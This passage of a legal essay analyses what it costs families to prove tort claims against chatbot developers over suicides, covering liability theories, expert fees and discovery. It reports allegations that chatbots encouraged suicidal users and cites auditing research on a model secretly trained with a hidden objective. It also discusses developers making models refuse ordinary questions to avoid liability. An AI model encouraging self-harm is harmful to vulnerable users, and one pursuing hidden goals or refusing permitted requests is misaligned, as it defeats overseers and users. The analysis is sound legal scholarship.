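A failure-to-warn claim avoids the question of design, but the parents have to prove what the developer knew or should have known about the risk, so they again need its internal documents. They must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Some courts help by presuming that people heed warnings. At the motion to dismiss, Garcia met this requirement by alleging that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. Goldman asks whether she was the person the company should have warned, since her son was the user. The parents of a 19-year-old have a harder time, because a warning would normally have gone to him, and they would need evidence that he would have acted on it while suicidal.

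A manufacturing defect is the easiest kind of defect to prove. If a bottle explodes because of a crack, the plaintiff has to show that it differs from the bottles the company meant to make, not that the company was careless. But users of a chatbot generally share the same model, so a dangerous tendency is a fault in the whole product line. Ramakrishnan thinks such failures therefore probably do not count as manufacturing defects.

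### Strict liability without a defect

People who carry on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, are liable for the harm it causes however careful they are. This rule almost certainly does not cover chatbots, though if it did, the parents would save the whole cost of proving breach or defect. Courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of the law, an activity in common use cannot qualify as abnormally dangerous, and nearly half of American adults reported using AI chatbots by June 2026. The claim would therefore cost little to argue but have very little chance of success. A legislature could change the rule, and some scholars want it to apply to a narrower group of capabilities, such as designing pathogens.

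Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work. Several scholars would treat AI models like employees for this purpose. The parents would then only have to show that a human adviser who sent the same messages would have committed a tort, and the conversation records would supply most of the evidence. Courts would first have to accept the analogy, since an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort.

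Ramakrishnan gives an example of how the analogy could fail. A user tells one of a company's chatbots that he is suicidal, and a week later asks another of its chatbots about tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot has no access to the first conversation, so its answer looks innocent, even if the company ought to have connected the two conversations. The user's family would have to go back to proving that the company was negligent.

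### Garcia and the question of whether a chatbot is a product

The products liability theories are available only if a chatbot is a product. In the leading ruling, issued in Garcia's case in May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects.

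The claims for negligence, failure to warn, deceptive marketing and unjust enrichment also survived. So did two theories against Google, one that it had made a component of a defective product and one that it had knowingly assisted Character.AI. Goldman, a critic of the ruling, thinks the component theory could expose any company that supplies a language model to strict liability for what its customers build. That would let plaintiffs sue a richer defendant.

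The distinction between the app and its contents requires plaintiffs to tie the death to a feature of the software, even though the most striking evidence is what the chatbot wrote. Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, researched the app's design as an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers, according to its *Litigation Case Study*.

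Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related suits, so no court will test the ruling. Courts have split over whether other kinds of software are products. The Missouri Court of Appeals held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In 2023, a federal judge in California allowed products liability claims over some features of social media platforms. A California state judge held that year that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them proceed, and the state plaintiffs won a verdict in March 2026. The grouped ChatGPT cases are also in California's state courts, so their lawyers would take a large risk by relying on products liability alone. In the European Union, new legislation settles the question by covering software, including AI, that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026.

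### Defences that come before the evidence

A developer can try to end the case before discovery with arguments, such as free speech, that have little to do with how careful it was. The defendants in Garcia argued, in a motion that AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes, that courts have consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech by media and technology companies, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. They also invoked their users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge let the company assert that right but was not ready to hold that the words were speech. Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong not to treat them as speech and expected the defendants to raise the argument again. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free speech group, notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to immediately appeal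 the denial of a motion to dismiss, so plaintiffs may have to win the point again years later.

Another early defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability as publishers of material that someone else provided. Social media companies have used it to defeat some claims. It seems weaker for chatbot developers because their own models write the replies, but a plaintiff's firm still has to plan for it. Developers also argue that a user's misuse was unforeseeable, as OpenAI has in the suit over the Florida State University shooting.

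The expense of these disputes is mostly lawyers' time, but they also lower the chance of recovery. Suppose they add $50,000 to the $400,000 case and have a 25 percent chance of ending it before the firm spends the original $400,000. The expected cost falls to $350,000 because the firm sometimes loses early. But the chance of recovery also falls, from 40 to 30 percent, so the break-even damages rise from $2.5 million to about $2.9 million.

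### The argument over negligence

Legal scholars who write about AI have mostly favoured stricter rules than negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is one of the main proponents of strict liability and the one Ramakrishnan answers at greatest length. Weil objects that courts in negligence cases ask which precaution the defendant should have taken, even though some harmful behaviour by advanced models may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, the victim gets nothing, even if it should not have released the model at all.

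Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was unpreventable. The developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

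This last finding helps him less than he suggests. If a jury accepts that OpenAI took reasonable precautions, the family loses, which is the result Weil objects to. Proving that a company should not have released a general-purpose model could also be very expensive, because the parents' experts would have to weigh its risks against its value to hundreds of millions of users. In an ordinary case, they would only need to identify one missing safeguard.

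Weil's other main argument is that strict liability would make causation easier to prove. In a negligence case, the parents must show that the developer's carelessness caused the death, not merely that the chatbot did. If the carelessness was too little testing, they have to prove that more testing would have revealed the problem and led the company to fix it or delay the release. Under strict liability they could skip this step. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the requirement when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was wrongful because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happened, a jury may infer that the act caused it. But a law firm cannot know whether its judge will relax the requirement, so it would still have to budget for the evidence.

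Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while collecting only part of the benefit. He imagines a lawyer who tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, asks about suicide, and later uses what he learned to kill himself. A developer that had to pay in such cases would have good reason to make its model refuse these questions from everyone, including researchers. Weil and Shavell would address this by having the government subsidise beneficial activities. Ramakrishnan replies, probably correctly, that a general subsidy would leave the developer with just as much reason to block each risky answer, and that a subsidy for individual kinds of answers would be nearly impossible to run.

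The objection has little force in the case of the 19-year-old, because nobody benefits from a chatbot that encourages suicide. Ramakrishnan accepts this and is open to a narrow form of strict liability for such behaviour, though he would rather let juries infer carelessness from the behaviour itself. So in the most blatant cases, the two sides disagree more about how to hold developers liable than about whether to do so. They disagree more about cases such as a plausible but mistaken medical diagnosis. Strict liability would make those claims much cheaper to bring, but developers might stop offering a useful service. Negligence protects the service, but some of the people the service injures will be unable to find a lawyer.

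Ramakrishnan argues that a developer facing a catastrophe larger than its total assets has less reason to take care under strict liability, because it would lose everything whether or not it had been careful. He also acknowledges that negligence suits reveal how companies behave, which can help regulators and the public. But the plaintiff pays to obtain this information, and Ramakrishnan doubts that it is fair to make an injured person pay for a public benefit.

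### Dividing the fault

Even a plaintiff who proves her case may not recover her full loss, because in most states the jury divides fault by percentage. In a suicide case the user is also the victim, so the developer will try to assign fault to him. Most states reduce the award by the victim's share of fault, and many of them bar recovery once that share reaches 50 or 51 percent. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim can defeat a negligence claim. When someone else used the AI system to cause the harm, recovery also depends on whether the developer owes only its own share (several liability) or can be made to pay the other wrongdoer's share too (joint and several liability).

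The table applies these rules to the $400,000 case, with a 40 percent fee and a 40 percent chance of recovery.

| Rule and finding | Effect | Total loss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The developer bears all the fault | None | $2.5 million |
| Award reduced by the victim's share, 30% | *D* falls by 30% | $3.6 million |
| Contributory negligence, with an even chance that the jury finds the victim at fault | *p* halves | $5 million |
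| Several liability, with 40% of the fault on a user who cannot pay | *D* falls by 40% | $4.2 million |
| Joint and several liability, with the same finding | None | $2.5 million |

An experiment from November 2026 suggests that developers may benefit from this division. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each read two of four short scenarios: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again.

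Of the 190 participants whose answers to both scenarios passed a comprehension check, 69 (36 percent) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once, in 97 answers altogether. In 71 of those answers, the participant moved some of the AI system's share to the victim, the user or both when the AI system could no longer be assigned fault. One participant first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system, then changed this to 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user. Under several liability, the company would owe $30,000 of a $100,000 loss. It would have owed $55,000 if the participant had moved the AI system's whole share to the company.

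The figure of 71 overstates the problem, because many participants scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers. Real jurors would also hear lawyers' arguments and discuss the case with each other, and nobody would first invite them to blame the AI system. None of the scenarios involved a suicide, so the results are only a loose guide to how a jury would treat the 19-year-old.

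In the last round, the researchers explained a fault-share rule to participants and showed them how much money their percentages would produce. Some learned rules with a sharp cut-off, such as contributory negligence, while a comparison group learned only gradual ones. The cut-off rules raised the proportion of findings on the side of the cut-off that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could impose joint and several liability on careless deployers and users of generative AI without jurors inventing fault to make a rich defendant pay. Joint and several liability would protect a plaintiff from a user who cannot pay, but it would not restore money she loses because the jury blames her.

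### What legislatures have changed

Two California laws bear directly on proof. AB 316 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to take certain precautions, including against suicidal content, and allows people injured by a violation to sue. A plaintiff who can point to a specific statutory duty may need less expert evidence about what a reasonable company would have done. SB 243 took effect in January 2026, too late for the Shamblins, whose son died in 2025. Florida and Michigan legislators have proposed similar rights to sue over companion chatbots.

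Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, covers discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. It divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. Colorado normally makes each defendant pay only its own share. If courts apply that approach here, a rejected job applicant who sues only the employer could lose the software developer's share of her damages. To recover everything, she would have to sue both and pay to investigate both.

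The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law on products liability principles. It was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan published his article in 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Such a statute could spare plaintiffs the argument over whether a chatbot is a product, but they would still have to pay for experts when a design claim depended on showing that the developer could have built something safer.

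## What expert witnesses do in AI cases and what they cost

A juror can read the messages in which a chatbot encouraged a 19-year-old to kill himself, but can't tell from the messages alone why the model wrote them or whether he would have lived without them. Courts let experts give opinions on such questions, while ordinary witnesses mostly have to keep to what they saw and heard. The 19-year-old's parents might need five experts for their case against the developer.

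| Expert | Question |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Why did the model reply as it did, and could the developer have built a safer one at the time? |
| Human-factors or child-safety specialist | How do people his age respond to the chatbot's features, and would a warning have worked? |
| Epidemiologist | Can talking to a chatbot make people more likely to kill themselves? |
| Psychiatrist | Did this chatbot contribute to this death? |
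| Economist | How much income and support has the family lost? |

Some cases need fewer experts. Parents who base their case on what an ordinary user would expect of a chatbot may try to do without the engineer, and the economist has little to calculate if their son supported nobody financially.

The nearest example of a full trial is *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her. Jurors heard from therapists, engineers, executives and the plaintiff over five weeks, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Hollingsworth LLP's *Matt Malinowski Interviewed About Expert Witness Roles in $6M Verdict* (2026) says experts in psychiatry, neuroscience, pediatrics and media played a pivotal part in the verdict. Hollingsworth is a law firm, and its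 partner spoke about the case from the defence side.

### General and specific causation

The epidemiologist addresses general causation, which is whether a product can cause a certain kind of injury in anyone, and the psychiatrist addresses specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's injury. In drug and chemical litigation, a plaintiff normally has to prove both, and chatbot developers will probably argue that plaintiffs suing them must do the same.

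Epidemiological studies can show that an exposure and an illness tend to occur together, but an expert has to judge whether the exposure causes the illness. A common method, the Bradford Hill analysis, weighs nine factors, such as how strong the association is and whether the exposure came first. There is still little evidence to weigh on whether chatbots cause suicide. Suicide is rare, so a study would need many users, and no researcher could ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that might encourage them to kill themselves. Researchers who only observed users would struggle to tell whether a chatbot made them suicidal or they were already suicidal when they turned to it. Developers also replace their models so often that a finding about one may not hold for the next.

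Cases involving delusions raise the same difficulty. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects companies to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He compares this to the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis.

California courts can admit an expert's opinion even if no study has reached the same conclusion. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. One of his experts estimated that the exposure would cause roughly three or four extra cancers of all kinds per thousand people, but no study had linked diesel to lymphoma. The trial judge excluded all three of the son's causation experts and dismissed the case. The appeal court reversed, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard should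 not lose the chance to have their case heard because the medical literature is unfinished. The families suing over ChatGPT can make nearly the same argument.

They may also argue that they need no epidemiologist, because everyone knows words can push a person towards suicide. In 2017, a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for urging a friend to kill himself. It is unclear whether a civil court would accept the comparison with a chatbot, so a cautious law firm would still budget for an epidemiologist.

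Even a good study may not prove specific causation. Suppose a study found that using a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by half. Of every 150 suicides among users, about 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one is about a third. A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, and the study alone would show that only if it found that the risk had more than doubled.

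The psychiatrist has to fill the gap with evidence about the individual. If that person has died, the psychiatrist reconstructs their state of mind from medical records, messages and interviews, a method called a psychological autopsy. Defendants search the same records for other causes. Michigan Public reports that lawyers for Meta and Google stressed the abuse K.G.M. had suffered at home and pointed out that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Google's lawyers also noted that she had averaged only half an hour a day on YouTube in recent years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* (2026). A psychiatrist hired by the companies testified that she had used the platforms to cope and would probably have had the same troubles without them.

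She won anyway, partly because California law requires only that the defendant's conduct be a substantial factor in the harm, not its sole cause. OpenAI is preparing a similar defence against the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16. It says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

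Families in these cases have better evidence of exposure than most people who sue over a chemical. The chat history records what the chatbot wrote and when, and a psychiatrist can check whether the user's plans became more definite afterwards.

### What experts charge

SEAK, a company that trains expert witnesses, surveyed more than a thousand of them in 2024. The median respondent charged $450 an hour for reviewing files and preparing, $475 for depositions and $500 for testifying in court. Experts chose whether to answer and reported their own fees, and those who testify for a living may have been more likely to reply. The average fee for trial testimony in SEAK's *2021 EW Fee Survey Summary Report* (2021) was $550, higher than the 2024 median, probably because a few very expensive experts raised the average.

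Expert Institute's *Expert Witness Fee Calculator* gives lower averages of $356 for an initial review, $448 for depositions and $478 at trial, drawn from more than 100,000 cases. The company, which makes its money by finding experts for lawyers, criticises rival surveys as self-selected. That criticism is partly fair, but the company's own data may underrepresent the well-known experts whom lawyers approach directly.

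None of these figures is specific to AI. Engineers are generally not expensive, and only about one in five of the consultants in IEEE-USA's 2025 fee survey charged $300 an hour or more. Experts in prominent technology cases can charge much more. The psychiatrist who testified for Meta and Google charged $1,000 an hour, according to Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (2026). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, testified for Elon Musk in the 2026 trial of his claims against OpenAI. The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour* reports that Russell charged $5,000 an hour for up to 40 hours and $1,500 an hour after that, and expected about $235,000 in all, which implies about 63 hours of work.

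### A budget for one case

The next table estimates the cost of the five experts in the parents' case, using SEAK's median rates and guesses for the hours. The engineer gets the most hours because testing a model and a safer alternative takes a long time. The side that takes an expert's deposition usually pays for the expert's time, so the parents' firm also has to pay to question the developer's experts. The budget assumes the developer has five experts too.

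| Item | Preparation hours | Hours at trial | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | 200 | 16 | $98,000 |
| Human-factors specialist | 60 | 8 | $31,000 |
| Epidemiologist | 100 | 8 | $49,000 |
| Psychiatrist | 80 | 8 | $40,000 |
| Economist | 30 | 4 | $15,500 |
| Deposing the developer's five experts, 8 hours each | | | $19,000 |
| Total | 470 | 44 | $252,500 |

The standard example in earlier calculations was a case that cost a law firm $400,000, including $150,000 in expenses, with a 40 percent chance of recovery and a 40 percent fee. Suppose $120,000 of those expenses went to experts. If the other $280,000 stays constant, the expert budget changes the break-even damages as follows.

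| Spending on experts | Total cost | Break-even damages |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 (the standard example) | $400,000 | $2.5 million |
| $252,500 (all five at median rates) | $532,500 | $3.3 million |
| $389,500 (the same, but the engineer costs $235,000) | $669,500 | $4.2 million |
| $554,000 (everyone charges $1,000 an hour) | $834,000 | $5.2 million |

Every extra $100,000 spent on experts adds $625,000 to the damages a family must have suffered before a firm can afford to take the case. The effect is smaller if the firm recovers its expenses from the client's share when it wins. On that basis, paying all five experts at median rates raises the damages needed to break even from about $2.1 million to $2.6 million.

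Better experts should also improve the chance of recovery. If the $252,500 panel raised it from 40 to about 53 percent, the break-even point would stay at $2.5 million. An increase that large may well be realistic for a family that would otherwise have no expert on causation, but a second expert on the same question would rarely help so much.

### How a judge screens experts

Federal judges use Federal Rule of Evidence 702 to decide whether to exclude an expert. The expert must be qualified and have knowledge that will help the jury. The opinion must rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, which the expert must apply reliably to the case.

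In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether an expert's method can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known error rate and the standards that control it, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. An engineer who fed a conversation to the model 500 times and counted the dangerous replies could give the judge an error rate, and would be much harder to exclude than one who simply read the transcript and called the design unsafe.

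An amendment that took effect in December 2023 added that the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets these requirements. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal courts' committee on evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that judges were already supposed to apply that standard, but many had been leaving doubts about reliability to the jury. Defence lawyers say some still do, and Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) makes that complaint about the federal litigation over young people's use of social media.

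Judges have recently excluded expert evidence offered by both plaintiffs and defendants. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in March 2026, the judge in the federal social media litigation barred the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children. The same month, the judge handling claims that toxic metals in baby food caused autism and attention disorders excluded some of the parents' evidence on general causation, according to Mealey's *Causation Experts Limited In MDL Alleging Toxins In Baby Food* (2026).

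A plaintiff has more to lose from a ruling that excludes experts, because she has the burden of proof. In the budget above, the parents' firm would have spent about $230,000 of its $252,500 on experts by the time of the ruling, plus most of the lawyers' time before trial. One ruling can also end many cases. In December 2022, a federal judge in Florida excluded the plaintiffs' general-causation experts in the litigation over the heartburn drug Zantac and ruled for the manufacturers, defeating thousands of claims.

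California, where the grouped ChatGPT cases are pending, has its own test for admitting expert testimony. Judge Carolyn Kuhl applied it to eleven of the plaintiffs' general-causation experts in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). She wrote that a judge's job is to exclude "clearly invalid and unreliable" opinions, not to pick the better of two experts. The companies argued that none of the eleven had separated the effect of the platforms' design from the effect of other users' posts, for which federal law protects the companies. She rejected that as a general objection, assessed each expert individually, and allowed ten of the eleven to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*).

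Courts can still exclude experts under this test. Kuhl contrasts *Garner* with a 2023 case about a diabetes drug, in which the plaintiffs' expert relied on a single study whose authors had warned that the result might be a false positive. The expert set aside other human studies that found no link, and the appeal court upheld his exclusion. An expert who built a theory of chatbot-induced delusion on one early study would also risk exclusion. Even judges who admitted the first experts may be stricter later. Malinowski, the Hollingsworth partner, points out that plaintiffs' lawyers tend to try their strongest case first and that defendants learn from it. He notes that the litigation over the weedkiller Roundup began with large verdicts for plaintiffs, followed by a run of defence wins.

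### Proposed Rule 707

A law firm might try to save money by replacing an expert with an AI system. For example, the parents' lawyers could run their son's 40,000 messages through a program that scores suicide risk and have a paralegal present the scores. Rule 702 covers such a program when an expert relies on it, but it isn't clear that the rule applies when someone with no expertise presents the results. The evidence committee drafted Rule 707 to apply the same reliability requirements in that situation.

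The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the response was mixed. In May 2026 it revised the draft but decided not to seek another round of comments, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn instead. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The rule may never take effect, as Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

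The revised draft would save plaintiffs little. It would require an expert to explain how the AI system reached its result, except in unusual cases, such as when a system has convincing validation tests. Developers would face the same requirement if they offered an AI analysis in their defence. The rule would not cover the chatbot's messages to the son, because his parents would offer them as the cause of the harm, not as an opinion for the jury to rely on. It would apply only in federal courts.

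### Are independent AI experts scarce?

A plaintiff's lawyer could easily find an economist or a psychiatrist with no ties to OpenAI, but an independent engineer may be harder to find. Many of the people who know most about large models work for the companies that build them, and a professor who relies on a developer for grants, computing power or access to models may not want to testify against it.

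Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) traced the funding of computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding could be identified had received money from large technology companies. But the study predates ChatGPT, and a past grant from Google doesn't stop a researcher from testifying against OpenAI, though OpenAI's lawyers will bring it up.

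Russell's fame probably explains much of his fee, so the fee is weak evidence of a shortage of experts. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he was the only expert Musk called on AI technology, but Musk could have afforded several more and may have wanted only one. A case about a chatbot's safeguards needs someone who has built and tested such systems, and that person need not be famous.

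The firms that brought the first chatbot suits did find experts, and former employees of technology companies can also serve as experts. The eleven experts offered in the California social media cases included Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook. A former engineer can explain how a company tests its products, but confidentiality agreements may limit what information the engineer can use, and the engineer may not be qualified to say whether the product makes people ill.

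Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about their willingness to testify, or lawyers about how many researchers refuse. Plaintiffs' firms that specialise in these cases can evidently find experts. A lawyer with one client and no contacts in the field would probably find it much harder. Experts on how frontier models are trained are likely to be the hardest to replace.

### Cheaper expert evidence

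Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert and decide how the parties split the fee, and California judges have a similar power. A judge could order the developer to pay most of the fee at first. A neutral engineer might also get access to the model more easily, since the developer could not object that its secrets were going to an opponent's witness. But judges rarely appoint experts, and even then the parties usually hire their own as well.

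A neutral opinion can also defeat a weak case. In 1996, the federal judge overseeing the silicone breast implant litigation appointed a panel of four scientists. Two years later, they reported no good evidence that the implants caused the immune-system diseases that many of the women suing blamed on them. A panel on chatbots and suicide that reported now might say only that the research is too limited to support a conclusion, and jurors could take that as a finding for the developer.

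Sharing experts looks more useful. If 12 families split the cost of preparing the engineer, the human-factors specialist and the epidemiologist, and of deposing the opposing experts, the break-even damages for each family would fall from $3.3 million to about $2.3 million. They could not share the psychiatrist's work, because a psychiatrist would have to study each person's life separately. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' description of the first eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

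Published safety research can reduce the hours an expert needs. If researchers have shown that a model encourages suicidal users in long conversations, the engineer can start from their method and check that it applies to the version the son used. The engineer usually still has to testify, because the hearsay rule normally excludes statements made outside court. Federal courts make an exception for reliable scientific publications, but only when an expert relies on them or is questioned about them, and California's exception is narrower.

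A developer's own research is easier to use, because a plaintiff can generally offer a company's statements against it without an expert to vouch for them. If OpenAI had published a test showing that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, the parents could use the report to show that the company knew of the risk. They would still need the psychiatrist to connect the weakness to their son's death. Developers might respond by publishing less.

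## Getting evidence about a model from its developer

The parents of the 19-year-old already have their son's conversations with the chatbot, which are important evidence. Their lawyers and experts have to get almost everything else from the developer through discovery. The table lists items roughly from best to worst value for money. This ranking is an estimate, because nobody seems to have published separate prices for them.

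| Evidence | Cost of getting and using it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| The user's transcripts | Low, if the family can open the account | What the chatbot wrote, and when |
| System prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Low, usually a few pages per version | What the developer told the model to do |
| Moderation logs for this user | Low to moderate | Whether automatic filters noticed the danger, and what the company did next |
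| Safety test results | Moderate, because an expert has to interpret them | Which risks the developer knew about before release |
| Emails and launch decisions | High, because of document review and depositions | Carelessness, and grounds for punitive damages |
| A working copy of the model version involved | High, mostly for the engineer's time | How often the model fails, and whether a safer design would fail less |
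| Training data | Very high | Sometimes the origin of a behaviour |
| Weights (the numbers inside the model) on their own | Very high | Seldom much |

After the transcripts, moderation logs may give plaintiffs the most useful evidence for the money. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If the logs confirm this, a jury can understand it without an engineer to explain it.

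Emails cost far more, but they can decide a case. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the families suing over ChatGPT will ask for internal safety evaluations, records of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and messages about product plans. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, describe the danger from the defence side. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company's engineers have to admit under oath that it switched safety features off by default because they reduced use of the product.

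### What a plaintiff can prove about an opaque model

An engineer can read every number in a large model and still be unable to explain why it wrote a particular sentence. But a plaintiff can sometimes prove that the developer was careless without that explanation. For example, if the developer's staff warned in emails that the model encouraged suicidal users and managers released it anyway, those emails can prove it.

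Testing can show that the model is dangerous without explaining why. Suppose an engineer gives a preserved copy of the model the first 300 messages of the son's conversation, has it write the next reply 500 times, and finds that 60 replies encourage suicide. The failure rate at that point is 12 percent, give or take about 3 percentage points. If a different system prompt cuts the number of such replies to 10, or 2 percent, the parents have evidence of a safer design. The computing is cheap. OpenAI used to charge outside programmers $2.50 for a million tokens (word fragments) of input to GPT-4o, so 500 runs of a 100,000-token conversation would have cost about $125.

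The test measures one reply at a time, so it does not show how likely the whole conversation would be to go the same way again. It also needs the original system prompt, filters and stored memories about the user, because a copy of the weights without them may behave quite differently from the chatbot he used.

A model's opacity is a bigger problem for the plaintiff when they have to connect a particular mistake to the harm. An engineer may be unable to say which part of the training made the model encourage suicide, or whether another month of testing would have fixed it. According to National Law Review, developers may also argue that the usual design-defect test doesn't suit a product whose outputs nobody can trace to specific programming.

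Interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal calculations represent, could fill some of these gaps. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, thinks it cannot yet supply the proof a tort case needs and would have courts rely mainly on logs of what the user and the system did. Yao's view seems right for single outputs. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the steps behind individual answers from one model, but the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

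Research on general tendencies looks more useful. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal measure of how far a model has drifted from its normal helpful character. Emotional, therapy-like conversations increased the drift in three openly available models, and limiting the drift made harmful replies less common. An expert could use a similar measure to argue that a developer could have detected and prevented the drift during a long conversation. The expert would need the weights of the chatbot the son used to show this for that chatbot.

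Access to the weights and training data also helps an expert who doesn't know what to look for. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to pursue an unusual goal. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

### Trade secrets and inspection rooms

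A developer generally can't withhold relevant evidence just because it is a trade secret. The judge instead issues a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Lawyers can spend weeks arguing over its terms. Such orders often require the plaintiff to name her experts in advance so that the developer can object to anyone who works for a competitor. This further narrows her choice of independent engineers.

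The developer may insist that experts inspect weights, source code and training data in a supervised room or on a locked-down computer, with no internet connection and strict limits on copying. If two experts each spend ten eight-hour days there at $450 an hour, the parents' firm pays $72,000 before travel. In the standard example, that adds $450,000 to the damages the firm needs to break even.

The inspection itself can go wrong. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and OpenAI gave their experts machines to search its training data on. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names that made it usable. The lawyers said they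 had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested, and denied losing any files.

Protective orders also raise the cost of later cases. Unless the order allows sharing, the next family's lawyers have to request the same documents themselves, even if they know another firm has them.

### Old versions, deleted data and outside companies

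OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in the first ChatGPT suits, from the chatbot in February 2026. A developer can keep a model after withdrawing it from sale, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But developers often update models, prompts and filters, and the parents need the combination that was running on particular days.

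A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore send a letter early, listing the account, the dates and the model version. If electronic evidence is lost, a judge can order measures to repair the damage under Federal Rule 37(e). The harshest penalties require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and proving that takes more discovery. Weak penalties may give developers a reason to keep fewer records in the first place.

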